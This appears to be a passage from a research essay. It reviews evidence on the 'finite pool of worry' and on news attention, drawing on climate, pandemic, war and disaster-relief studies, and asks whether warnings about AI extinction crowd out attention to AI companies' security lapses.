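Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, when the country had been in lockdown for three months. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Ratings on the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Cohen's d, which is the change divided by the spread of people's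 answers (the standard deviation), was 0.09 for this question, just under the usual threshold of 0.10 for even a small effect in this kind of research. Belief that climate change is real went up slightly, with values of d from 0.05 to 0.08.

Between the two surveys, Britain saw school strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and heavy coverage of Australian wildfires. Evensen and colleagues considered whether any of these had cancelled out the effect of the virus on concern about climate change. But people who had heard about these events showed no greater change in how severe they thought climate change was. A more serious weakness is that the survey measured belief and perceived seriousness but did not directly measure worry.

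Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, followed 7,998 Norwegians from January 2020, before the virus reached Norway, to January 2021. They found a small but statistically significant drop in worry about climate change. The average among all respondents in each year, including people who answered only once, fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. With a standard deviation of about 1.1, the drop was roughly 0.08 standard deviations, similar in size to the one decline in the British data.

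Elsewhere, climate concern held steady or grew. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) reports that Germans' concern about the climate and the environment did not fall during the pandemic and was higher for a time. In *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues used nationally representative surveys from 28 European countries and found that climate concern rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, including a slight rise between 2020 and 2021.

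National averages can move for many reasons, so a better test is whether the people who worried most about the virus were the ones whose climate worry fell. Gregersen and colleagues asked 2,065 members of their Norwegian panel how much they feared that they or their families would catch the virus, and the answers did not predict who had become less worried about the climate. The decline was concentrated among people born before 1980. Younger Norwegians showed no significant change, although they were about as worried about infection as most older people. Something other than fear of infection therefore probably caused the decline. However, infection rates in Norway were low and few people were very frightened, so fear of the virus may never have been strong enough to displace much other worry.

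Stefkovics and colleagues found that people across Europe who feared COVID-19 more also worried more about climate change. Stefkovics and Hortay (2022), in *Fear of COVID-19 reinforces climate change beliefs*, had reached a similar conclusion from a survey in autumn 2020. This kind of evidence can't show that one fear reinforces the other, as the title claims, because some people are generally anxious and will report high worry about any threat they are asked about.

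Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) came closest to dealing with that problem in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, which measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. An earlier presentation of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, describes about 15,000 survey responses collected over time in six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, and another 5,000 from a representative American sample in April 2020. When a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too. Comparing people with their earlier selves removes differences in temperament, but a bad month at home could still raise both worries.

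In the American sample, each additional point of worry about COVID-19 went with 0.49 of a point more worry about climate change, after adjustment for party, ideology, age, income and several other characteristics, according to the supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* The figure was 0.17 for the economy, 0.07 for immigration and 0.01 for illegal immigration, the last too small to distinguish from zero. General anxiety, a habit of choosing high numbers, or a bad mood of the kind Johnson and Tversky described should have raised all four by similar amounts. Instead, worry about the virus seems to have gone with worry about some threats more than others. Politics may explain part of this pattern, since worry about the virus already divided Americans by party, and survey scales for party and ideology measure these loyalties only roughly.

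Worry about climate change hardly changed as the pandemic grew. Sisco and colleagues related people's answers to the logarithm of daily cases and found a coefficient of 0.01. If they used natural logarithms, a thousandfold increase in cases would correspond to a rise of about 0.07 points in climate worry. Worry about terrorism did not change detectably. But people reported thinking less about both climate change and terrorism as cases rose.

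These studies are good evidence that worry about one threat does not greatly reduce worry about another. Even a pandemic changed climate concern by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in Britain and Norway, and in Norway the people most afraid of the virus were not the ones whose concern fell. The evidence that worry about one threat increases worry about another is weaker, since most of it is correlational. The findings carry some extra weight because two of the researchers had helped establish the idea of a finite pool of worry. Whitmarsh, who had attributed the decline of 2008 to the financial crisis, was one of Evensen's co-authors, and Weber was one of Sisco's.

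### War and newer tests

An invasion is a strong test of whether one threat can use up a person's capacity for worry. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 2,014 Ukrainians in September and October 2023. Interviewers asked people to rate how much the war had affected their lives, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change within three years. Just over half gave the war a 10. Their odds of being highly worried about such weather, rather than hardly worried, were 2.35 times those of people who gave the war a 5 or less (95 percent confidence interval 1.80 to 3.08).

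An odds ratio makes the gap sound larger than it is. Before adjustment, about 56 percent of the people who gave the war a 10 were highly worried about the weather, compared with 44 percent of the least affected. Among people who gave the war 6 to 9, the figure was 40 percent, and after adjustment this group did not differ reliably from the least affected. Błaszczyk and Dyczek interpreted this as a threshold, with only the most severe experiences making people alert to other dangers. A more mundane explanation is that some people choose the end of every scale, giving the war a 10 and calling themselves "very worried" about the weather. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but neither supports the finite-pool hypothesis.

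Experiments have produced more support for the idea of a finite pool of worry, though mostly by measuring support for policies rather than worry itself. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe a large European experiment by Philipp Genschel and colleagues in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policies, compared with a message about the climate alone. Adding a second subject may simply have weakened the climate message. Another experiment, by Adrian Rinscheid and Sebastian Koos, found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action. In *Credible Threat*, Ann Bostrom and colleagues found that Americans tended to favour policies against whichever threat they were thinking about, the pandemic or climate change, and took this as a sign of a finite pool. But people can favour spending on the threat they are thinking about and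 remain just as afraid of the other.

The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025) calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed. The studies would be hard to combine in a meta-analysis, which pools many results into one estimate, because they measure different things, such as belief that the climate is changing, fear of a storm and support for a carbon tax. These can easily change in different directions.

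The hypothesis is also difficult to refute in its strict form. As Marasco points out, a direct test would require measuring all of a person's worries over time, which is hardly feasible, so researchers check whether worry about one threat falls as worry about another rises. If climate worry holds steady during a pandemic, a defender of the finite pool can always reply that people stopped worrying about something the study didn't ask about, such as burglary. Critics of extinction warnings cannot use this reply because their claim is about a particular pair of worries, and AI companies would not benefit if worry about extinction displaced worry about burglary.

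### Questions that force a choice

Some of the disagreement comes from how surveys ask the question. In a made-up example, three people rate their worry about two AI risks from 0 to 10, before and after reading an extinction warning.

| | Missed alerts, before | Missed alerts, after | Extinction, before | Extinction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Carla | 8 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
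| Average | 6 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

All three have become more worried about missed alerts, but a pollster who asked only which problem worried them more would report that concern about missed alerts had fallen from 100 percent to 33 percent. All three would have chosen missed alerts before the warning, and only Carla would have chosen them afterwards.

Real surveys show a milder version of this. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Climate change remains big public concern despite pandemic* (2020), a company surveyed 7,200 adults in seven European countries in December 2019 and again the following June. The share who named climate change as the world's most pressing issue fell from 32 to 28 percent, while the share who named epidemics or diseases rose from 6 to 20 percent. Yet 69 percent still described themselves as "quite" or "a great deal" worried about climate change, little different from December.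 Even when respondents had to choose one issue, climate change lost only four points while epidemics gained fourteen, so most of that gain must have come from other answers.

The question format matters especially for Marasco's own research, which uses survey data from 31 European countries from 2012 to 2019. Respondents named the two most important issues they personally faced. Marasco converted the answers into shares that add up to 100 percent and analysed them with equations that ecologists use for competing species. The effect of economic concern on environmental concern looked like a finite pool 61 percent of the time, while the reverse effect looked like affect generalisation 62 percent of the time. Marasco concluded that both processes occur and can even occur together. But because the shares must add up to 100 percent, even if concern about the environment and the economy rises together,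 the share for crime, immigration or some other answer has to fall. Such data can therefore show which issues people prioritise, but not whether their capacity for worry is limited.

Asking people to rate each worry on a separate scale also has faults. Someone who has already answered 5 out of 5 cannot report an increase, and respondents can say they are very worried about everything, whereas a voter with one vote or a donor with fifty pounds has to choose. Asking people to name the most important problem may therefore better predict what a politician will hear about most. But that question measures priority, and worry about a threat can rise even as its priority falls. A poll in which extinction overtook security failures as the public's main concern about AI would be very weak evidence that people had stopped worrying about security.

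### From climate change to AI

Survey experiments on AI, such as those by Hoes and Gilardi, are more direct evidence about extinction warnings than studies involving a virus or a war. The climate studies can still help explain why the AI results might come out one way or the other, and how far to trust them outside a survey.

The first difficulty for the critics is that the distraction argument reverses the usual direction of the supposed effect. In the usual finite-pool account, an immediate danger displaces a remote one, as when a pandemic or a lost job makes the climate seem less urgent. The distraction argument requires a remote and disputed danger to displace something that has already happened, such as a break-in at a named company. Weber's own account gives a reason to doubt that this would be common, because she held that people respond much more strongly to what they have experienced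 than to what experts describe. On that view, the Hugging Face breach should displace worry about extinction more readily than the reverse. However, most people did not experience the breach either, and they read about both dangers.

Two risks from the same technology also have more in common than COVID-19 and climate change do, because they involve the same companies and often appear in the same news story. The American data from Sisco and colleagues suggest that this should help worry spread, since worry about COVID-19 went with much more worry about climate change than about immigration. Bostrom and colleagues found that people regarded the pandemic and climate change as similar in many ways. But Sisco and colleagues found that seeing the two as related did not fully explain why the worries rose together. Any spread would probably be uneven, with worry extending more readily to escaped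 agents than to biased hiring programs.

A different feature of the climate studies favours the critics. By 2020, many Europeans had worried about climate change for years. Evensen and colleagues suggested that it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, and that this might explain why concern lasted through the pandemic when it had apparently not lasted through the recession. Few people have a settled concern about unread alerts or late notification of victims. Those worries are new and fairly technical, so people may drop them as easily as some seem to have dropped their worry about climate change in 2008. Researchers could test this by following the same people through several AI incidents and checking whether concern about company security becomes harder to shift as it grows more familiar.

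When two threats are closely related, people might also judge one by comparing it with the other. The pandemic studies could not detect this, because nobody needed to compare a virus with a flood to decide how bad the flood was. Readers who see a missed alert described beside human extinction may come to think the alert trivial, even if their capacity for worry is not used up. But the same readers might think it much more serious on learning that the alert concerned an agent nobody could control. The effect probably depends on whether the writer presents the alert as competing with the larger danger for attention or as an early instance of it.

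Weber described another limit on people's responses, the single action bias, which surveys of worry would not detect. People who worry about a danger often take one step against it and then stop, even if another step would have been better. Weber thought that the first step relieves the feeling of danger. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an X-ray often stop searching and overlook others. Among the Argentine farmers, those who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or have crop insurance, although stored grain may simply have reduced their need for insurance. A voter whom Jacob Coxon's resignation alarmed about extinction might sign a petition to ban superintelligence, feel less worried about AI, and never ask what OpenAI did about its message board.

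## Whether attention to one threat takes attention from another

Critics of extinction warnings may have a stronger case about attention than about worry. People can fear two threats at once, but reporters, readers and legislators have limited hours to spend on them. Sisco and colleagues found evidence of this difference during the pandemic, when people thought less about climate change as cases rose but stayed about as worried about it.

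### Limits on news, readers and legislators

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. In this model, social problems compete for attention in public arenas, such as the news media and legislatures. Each arena has a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once, and a problem needs sustained drama to stay in view. Success in one arena often leads to success in another, as when newspaper stories prompt a hearing and the hearing leads to more stories.

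Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes a later summary of the resulting hierarchy. A few problems achieve "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists work to maintain it, and most stay on the margins. Human extinction from AI plainly had celebrity status in September 2026. Unread alerts and late notification of victims probably reach the middle group only when they lead to something dramatic, such as a break-in.

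The communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu (1992) gave rough figures for these limits in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*. An American network's evening news had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of The New York Times usually had seven or eight. Cable channels and newsletters were already adding more news, but Zhu saw little evidence that they had increased the number of issues covered, and they had not given people more time in the day. Even in surveys that let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

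Politicians hear about far more issues than most people and have to ration their time more strictly. Zhu quoted the political scientist Robert Eyestone, who observed that they often prefer to deal with "one problem at a time". People in Washington expected that only one AI safety bill had a chance before 2027, which fits Eyestone's observation.

### Zhu's zero-sum model

Zhu concluded that one issue usually rises at the expense of others, and built a model to test the idea. Suppose some people consider the budget deficit the country's most important problem and everyone else names a war. News about the deficit wins over some of the people concerned about the war, while news about the war wins over some of those concerned about the deficit. With only these two issues, the model is:

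*change in concern about the deficit = b × (deficit news × concern about the war) − c × (war news × concern about the deficit)*

The right-hand side uses news and concern from the previous period, and b and c measure how strongly each kind of news attracts people. A given amount of war news removes a fixed proportion of the people concerned about the deficit. An issue with few followers therefore loses the same share of them as a popular issue would, but it has many people to win over if reporters start to cover it.

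Zhu tested a version with three issues: the deficit, the Gulf crisis and the recession. The data covered 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991 and combined story counts from The New York Times' front page and three networks' evening news with 16 national polls on the most important problem facing the country. The deficit and the war competed as expected. Public concern shifted from the deficit to the war after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, back to the deficit around the federal government shutdown in October, and toward the war again as American forces built up in the Gulf.

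By contrast, stories about the deficit or the war increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters speculating about the damage to the economy. Stories about the recession had no statistically significant effect on concern about the deficit or the war. Zhu counted four of the six effects as fitting the zero-sum rule, but only two of those four were statistically significant.

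The polls also made competition easier to find because, like Marasco's data on worry, they forced people to choose between issues. Zhu had only 16 polls and filled in the missing weeks by drawing straight lines between them, which makes the evidence look more plentiful than it was.

The recession is the more useful precedent for AI. War stories gave readers a reason to think about the economy, and an article about extinction that describes the Hugging Face breach similarly gives them a reason to think about OpenAI's security. Articles that discuss only hypothetical superintelligence don't do this, and are more likely to take attention away from OpenAI's security.

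### The Sewol ferry

Attention can also shift from one party to another within a single incident. In April 2014 the South Korean ferry Sewol sank and more than 300 people died, most of them high school students. The public was furious with the government over the rescue, in which the coast guard never entered the ship. Then the police began a nationwide hunt for the ferry's owner, Byung-eun Yu, whose religious sect fascinated the newspapers. Many Koreans suspected the government of using Yu as a scapegoat.

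Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, counted online news stories, tweets and blog posts about the disaster over 122 days. When news about Yu rose by one standard deviation, news about the government tended to be 0.29 standard deviations lower. The relationship was at least as strong in two liberal newspapers (0.42 and 0.38) as in two conservative ones (0.28 and 0.37), although the liberal papers had reason to keep attacking a conservative government. It also appeared on Twitter (0.36) and in blogs (0.25). Space is not limited there, so something else must have been scarce, most likely the writers' time and interest.

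These are correlations. Coverage of Yu jumped when he was found dead, and the government may have done less that was newsworthy on days like that. Jang and Park also counted mentions, not accusations, and said it was unclear whether the government had deliberately encouraged the interest in Yu. The parallel with AI is still close, because a break-in by an AI agent also gives reporters two subjects, the agent and the company that was testing it. Attention to one could reduce attention to the other even if nobody mentions extinction.

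### Disasters during the Olympics

In 1998 a storm in India killed 250 people and affected 40,000. American television networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared the storm a disaster, which entitled the victims to American relief. About a year later a storm of similar size killed 278. On the same day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The networks covered the shooting and not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief.

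In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) examined whether this was typical, using 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. About 10 percent appeared on the networks' evening news, and 19 percent received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. The worst disasters attract both coverage and aid, so simply comparing disasters with and without coverage would have been misleading. Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that changed the coverage but was unrelated to how badly the victims needed help.

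Eisensee and Strömberg found two such things. One was the Olympic Games, which fill the news on dates fixed years in advance. The other, which they called news pressure, was the number of minutes the evening news gave its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. When a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson in October 1995, the top three items averaged 16 and a half minutes, and NBC reported nothing else that night. They then compared disasters of the same type, allowing for differences between countries, years and seasons.

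A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three news items ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster that happened when the top news items ran longest needed about six times as many deaths as one that happened when they ran shortest.

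Coverage mattered most for disasters that the networks would report only when little else was happening. For these, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, although the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 25 points. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, by contrast, was certain to bring relief whatever else was on television, and many small disasters would have received none in any case. Averaged over all disasters, the effect was probably no more than 16 points.

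Big news may instead have distracted the officials themselves, who would then have neglected floods abroad even if coverage had not changed. To check this, Eisensee and Strömberg excluded the third of each year's disasters that had the most competing news. The estimated effects were about as large, though less certain because fewer cases remained. A slow news day seems unlikely to make an ambassador more willing to help flood victims except through its effect on coverage.

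This is the best evidence the critics have, because it links lost coverage to a lost official response. But it also suggests that they should worry less about the most famous AI incidents. The Hugging Face breach was probably large enough for officials to investigate whatever else was in the news. If a small company tells a few hundred customers about a leak three weeks late, however, a state attorney general might learn of it and open an inquiry only if a newspaper reports it. If extinction warnings crowd out accountability, they probably do so in cases like this. The effect should also be weaker where the law requires an investigation, because the evidence comes from disaster declarations that American ambassadors could choose whether to make.

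Another reason for caution in applying the result to AI is that extinction warnings and security failures at AI companies often appear in the same story, whereas the Olympics and floods are unrelated. Eisensee and Strömberg also found that networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on a different continent in the previous three days, although they had expected that journalists might tire of the subject. Coverage of one escaped AI agent may likewise make coverage of the next more likely.

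### Climate change on social media during the pandemic

Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, studied whether the pandemic drew attention away from climate change. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) describes their analysis of nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021. Tweets about climate change fell from 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to Dunaief in *D. None of the Above*. The number fell even though Twitter gained users over this period and there was more climate news to discuss in 2021.

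The daily figures showed the same pattern. Every 1,000 new COVID-19 cases in the United States was associated with about 40 fewer climate tweets that day, and every 1,000 deaths with about 3,300 fewer. At that rate, a day with 100,000 new cases would have had about 4,000 fewer climate tweets. The 2019 average was roughly 22,000 a day.

Competition for attention may not explain the whole decline. The school strikes made 2019 an unusually busy year for climate campaigners, and lockdowns then stopped the marches that people would have tweeted about. Because lockdowns tended to follow infections, the daily figures cannot fully separate the effect of competition for attention from the effect of having fewer events to tweet about.

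The decline on Facebook was steeper. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined all the links that Americans shared there between August 2019 and December 2020, and found that sharing of climate content fell by 80 percent in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly in the autumn, when the country had record wildfires and droughts, so events could bring people back to a subject they had dropped even during a pandemic.

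Smirnov and Hsieh also found that when cases and deaths were higher, tweets about climate change were less negative and expressed less fear and anger. They took this as support for the finite pool of worry, but the finding conflicts with the surveys in which worry hardly changed. The emotional content of tweets is a poor measure of worry. If the most alarmed campaigners began tweeting about the virus while universities and energy companies kept posting announcements about the climate, the average climate tweet would become calmer without anyone worrying less. People may also express less fear in public than they feel, and most people never tweet about the climate.

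*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extends the work to nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022. It uses three word lists to detect emotion and controls for climate news, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 election. Fear and anxiety again declined when COVID-19 surged. The larger sample makes a coincidence less likely, but it does not show whether individual people became less worried or different people were posting.

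The same research found that the relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. People may have grown used to the virus, or campaigners may have resumed their work. If people grew used to the virus, they might also grow used to extinction warnings, and the first dramatic warning might displace more discussion than later ones.

### Burying bad news and changing the subject

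On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, a spin doctor for Britain's Labour Party, sent her superiors a memo recommending the day for releasing "anything we want to bury". *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (Zhuravskaya, 2017) cites the leaked memo as an example of how officials exploit a distracted press. Such written evidence is rare, so researchers usually have to infer officials' intentions from the timing of their actions.

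Durante and Zhuravskaya's *Attack When the World Is Not Watching* compares how often Israel attacked Palestinians on the day before major news events and on other days. The events were political and sports events that dominated American television news between 2001 and 2011, such as elections and presidential inaugurations. Israel carried out attacks on 53.2 percent of the days before these events, compared with 38.7 percent of other days.

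The details make a coincidence unlikely. The attacks coincided only with predictable events. The pattern held for operations with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians and bring bad publicity, but not for targeted killings, which the Israeli military considers too urgent to postpone. The attacks also came a day before the event. Zhuravskaya explains that American reports on the day after an attack were more likely to include funerals and interviews with relatives, so that was the coverage most worth avoiding. Durante and Zhuravskaya found no such timing in Palestinian attacks.

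This is strong circumstantial evidence of intent, and a 2002 statement by Major General Moshe Ya'alon supports it. Ya'alon, who was about to become chief of staff, said the military scheduled helicopter operations after dark so that people could not easily photograph them. But a statistical pattern cannot show why commanders chose a particular date for a particular attack, and the timing alone does not show that the strategy worked.

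The same method could be used to study AI companies. Some disclosures of lapses have a legal deadline, while companies choose the dates of others. If the disclosures whose dates companies chose tended to come out just before elections or other predictable big news, and those with deadlines did not, that would be good evidence that companies were choosing dates to avoid attention. Extinction warnings would be less useful for this unless the company knew they were coming, and few people could have planned a disclosure around Jacob Coxon's resignation.

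A company could instead create the distraction, which is closer to what critics such as Stoller suspect. *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion* (Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker, 2020) looked for this behaviour by Donald Trump during his first two years as president, when the special prosecutor Robert Mueller was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links to Trump's campaign. The researchers counted how often Trump's tweets mentioned China, jobs or immigration, three of his favourite subjects, and how often The New York Times and ABC News mentioned Russia or Mueller.

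Each additional ABC headline about the Mueller investigation was associated with about 0.2 more mentions of Trump's favourite subjects that day. Each additional mention was then followed by about 0.4 fewer occurrences of "Russia" or "Mueller" in the next day's New York Times. The evidence that Trump responded to the news is stronger than the evidence that he diverted it, because the estimate for The New York Times fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and some other estimates of diversion were weaker.

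Lewandowsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with subjects that posed no threat to Trump, including skiing, gardening and football, to check that they had not found a general quirk of his tweets or the news. They looked for pairs of words that he used more after coverage of a subject and that were followed by less coverage of it. Only 2 of 7,425 pairs met both conditions, a rate 40 times lower than for the Mueller investigation, which makes many explanations other than diversion less plausible. They cautioned, however, that unmeasured events could have produced the pattern, and that they could not infer whether Trump diverted attention on purpose or by intuition. They also thought it very unlikely that editors at The New York Times had meant to help him.

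A similar study of AI would check whether executives talk more about extinction in the days after bad news about their companies, and whether coverage of the bad news then declines. I expect any effect to be weaker than that of Trump's tweets, because a tweet about jobs moves the conversation away from Russia, whereas a warning about AI from the head of OpenAI keeps it on AI and quite possibly on OpenAI.

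### The share of coverage and the number of stories

Whether extinction stories have reduced attention to lapses can depend on whether one measures the number of stories about lapses or their share of AI coverage. In an invented example, news outlets publish 200 stories about AI each week, 40 of them about operational lapses. Then 60 new stories about extinction appear. If the outlets have no extra space and cut everything else in proportion, only 140 of the 200 stories remain, including 28 about lapses. But if the extinction stories come with a surge of interest in AI, the outlets might publish 500 stories a week, 60 of them about lapses. The number of stories about lapses would then be higher than before, but their share of coverage would have fallen from 20% to 12%.

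| | Before | Fixed space | Growing coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI stories | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| Stories about lapses | 40 | 28 | 60 |
| Share about lapses | 20% | 14% | 12% |
| Lapse stories among ten read at random | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

As coverage grows, the share of stories about lapses falls from 20 to 12 percent, but their number rises by half. A critic of catastrophic-risk framing could cite the falling share as proof that it distracts from lapses, while a defender could cite the rising number as proof that it doesn't.

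For operational accountability, the number of stories matters more than their share of coverage. A court or a Senate subcommittee cannot question a company about a lapse it doesn't know about, and one well-documented story may be enough to start an inquiry. That story is just as useful as evidence even if 440 others that week are about something else. More stories also usually mean more reporters calling former employees and asking for documents. This assumes that the extra 20 stories contain original reporting. If they all repeat the same press release, investigators learn nothing from them, so it would be better to count the separate lapses that reporters uncover.

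The share of coverage about lapses matters when officials act only under public pressure. After coverage grows, a reader who picks ten AI stories at random would see fewer about lapses than if the outlets had kept to their fixed space, even though more than twice as many stories about lapses are available. Voters may then complain less about lapses to their representatives, and a company that cares mainly about its reputation with customers would also benefit.

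Neither figure settles whether crowding out has occurred. Without the extinction stories, there might have been 80 stories a week about lapses, or still only 40.

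## Telling people that one risk matters more than another

Studies of worry and attention mostly examine how people's concern about one threat, or their attention to it, changes when another appears or fills the news. But people can also say outright that one threat matters more than another. This is an example of competing-risk framing, and it differs from only describing a risk.

A writer who says that missed alerts can wait until we have dealt with extinction is asking readers to care less about missed alerts. Readers who believe the claim have a reason to do so, and some may, even if there is no limit to people's worry or attention. A reader who believes only that AI could cause human extinction can go on caring about missed alerts as much as before.

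### Climate change in the back seat

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some commentators argued that governments should revive the economy first and deal with the climate later. Ecker, Butler and colleagues (2020), in *Using the COVID-19 economic crisis to frame climate change*, tested whether this argument persuades people. They wrote two opinion articles of about 225 words each. In one, they argued that the climate would have to "take a back seat" during the economic crisis while resources went into the recovery. In the other, they presented the response to the virus as a trial run for tackling climate change.

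In the first experiment, 560 American adults read one of the articles or nothing. They then answered seven questions about their concern over climate change and seven about their support for action against it. People who had read the back-seat article supported action less than people who had read nothing. The difference accounted for about 1.3 percent of the variation in support that remained after allowing for politics, beliefs about climate change and concern about COVID-19, and was roughly 0.3 standard deviations of that remaining variation. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 803 people and found an effect of about the same size (1.1 percent).

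The effect on concern was about half as large in both experiments and reached statistical significance only in the second. Some readers may have become less willing to act on climate change without becoming much less worried about it. Similarly, a voter might remain uneasy about security at AI companies but stop asking anyone to do something about it.

The trial-run article also discussed the pandemic and climate change together but had no detectable effect, which suggests that merely mentioning a second crisis does little harm. The back-seat article also gave an economic argument for waiting, so a ranking without reasons might persuade fewer people.

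Ecker and colleagues found no effect in an earlier version of the experiment. They then improved the instructions, recruited people from a different platform and excluded those who could not recall the gist of the article. These changes were sensible, but every new attempt is another chance to find an effect by luck. The second experiment makes luck a less likely explanation, though its effect on support for action was not significant without adjustments for politics and prior beliefs. The researchers had planned those adjustments in advance, and the effect remained significant without them when they pooled the two experiments. Both experiments measured responses to a single article, so they cannot show the effect of reading such articles for months.

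Some people in the second experiment also received the gist of the trial-run argument and a warning that opinion writers may have hidden agendas and present false choices. They were roughly as concerned about climate change as people who had read nothing, but they still supported action less. Pointing out a false choice may therefore offset only part of its effect.

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment exactly. The closest follow-up, *If it weren't for COVID-19…* (Bertolotti, Valla and Catellani, 2022), presented 149 people with a debate between two parties in an imaginary country. One party proposed a renewable energy plan, and the other replied that the country could have afforded it if not for earlier public spending. People supported the plan less when the scenario linked that spending to COVID-19. Neither party said that climate change mattered less, so an excuse for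 delay may have much the same effect as ranking the risks. But the sample was small, and students recruited the participants through personal contacts and social media.

Messages that connect two crises without ranking them seem to have a different effect. *The politics of intersecting crises* (Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments in the United States and Canada. Some people read only about COVID-19, while others also read that climate change resembles it, because both problems grow exponentially and early action works best against both. The comparison raised worry about climate change by an average of 0.085 standard deviations, a very small increase that did not appear reliably in every experiment. The distraction argument would predict a decrease.

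### When a mild remedy displaces a stronger one

People may also lose interest in one remedy because another is available, even if nobody has ranked any risks. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein showed this in 2019 with six experiments on a carbon tax. The milder alternative to the tax was a nudge, a policy that steers people without forbidding or taxing anything. This one would enroll households in renewable electricity by default and let them opt out.

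In the first experiment, 201 people imagined they were policymakers. When they could only accept or reject the tax, 70 percent accepted it. When they could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, 55 percent chose the tax, alone or with the nudge.

In another experiment, which emphasised how much the tax would raise the price of heating, transport and other goods, the nudge reduced support for the tax from 45 to 26 percent. A similar comparison in an earlier experiment found a drop of only 8 points, which could have been chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Among people offered a nudge towards retirement saving instead, support for the tax was still 44 percent, so a nudge reduced support only when it dealt with the same problem as the tax.

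Training in public policy didn't prevent the effect. Among 641 alumni of a public policy school, 76 percent backed the tax when they considered it first, compared with 59 percent when they considered the nudge first. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. Weber's single action bias would lower support for whichever policy came second, so it is probably not the explanation. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein thought the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost.

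In their last experiment, two kinds of information removed the effect. Support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. It rose to 72 percent when people also learned how little the nudge would reduce emissions, and to 73 percent when they learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Support for the nudge did not change significantly in either case. All these choices were hypothetical, and real voters would also hear from the tax's opponents.

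Proposing one remedy does not always reduce support for another. Bergquist and colleagues found that adding climate measures to an economic recovery package increased its popularity by about 12 points out of 100 in the United States and 14 in Canada, even when the package cost far more. Unlike the nudge, which offered people a way to avoid the tax, the climate measures were an addition to the package.

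A voluntary promise about AI might weaken demand for a law. Someone who hears that companies have accepted outside evaluators under the White House accord may decide that a legal duty to report incidents is unnecessary. The carbon tax experiments suggest that supporters of such a duty should explain how little a promise without penalties would achieve. They also suggest that a campaign to ban superintelligence is unlikely to reduce support for incident reporting, because the more burdensome policy in the experiments did not reduce support for the milder one. Reporting rules could more easily weaken support for a ban.

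### Adding and ranking in statements about AI

The 2023 extinction statement adds extinction from AI to other risks, placing it "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by Engagious, a firm that tests messages on focus groups, describes a script that also adds risks. The script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face breach and then to catastrophe, and ended with proposals for regulation. It worked with both conservatives and liberals, and Engagious did not have to talk people out of one concern to raise another. Focus groups cannot show how the wider public would respond.

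An audience may still infer a ranking that the writer did not intend. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans who disagreed with the extinction statement to explain why. The most common reason, given by 36 percent, was that other priorities mattered more. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Some of these people had apparently taken the statement's "alongside" to mean "as important as". They may still have wanted action on AI. No group saw the statement without the comparison, so we can't tell whether the comparison caused their disagreement.

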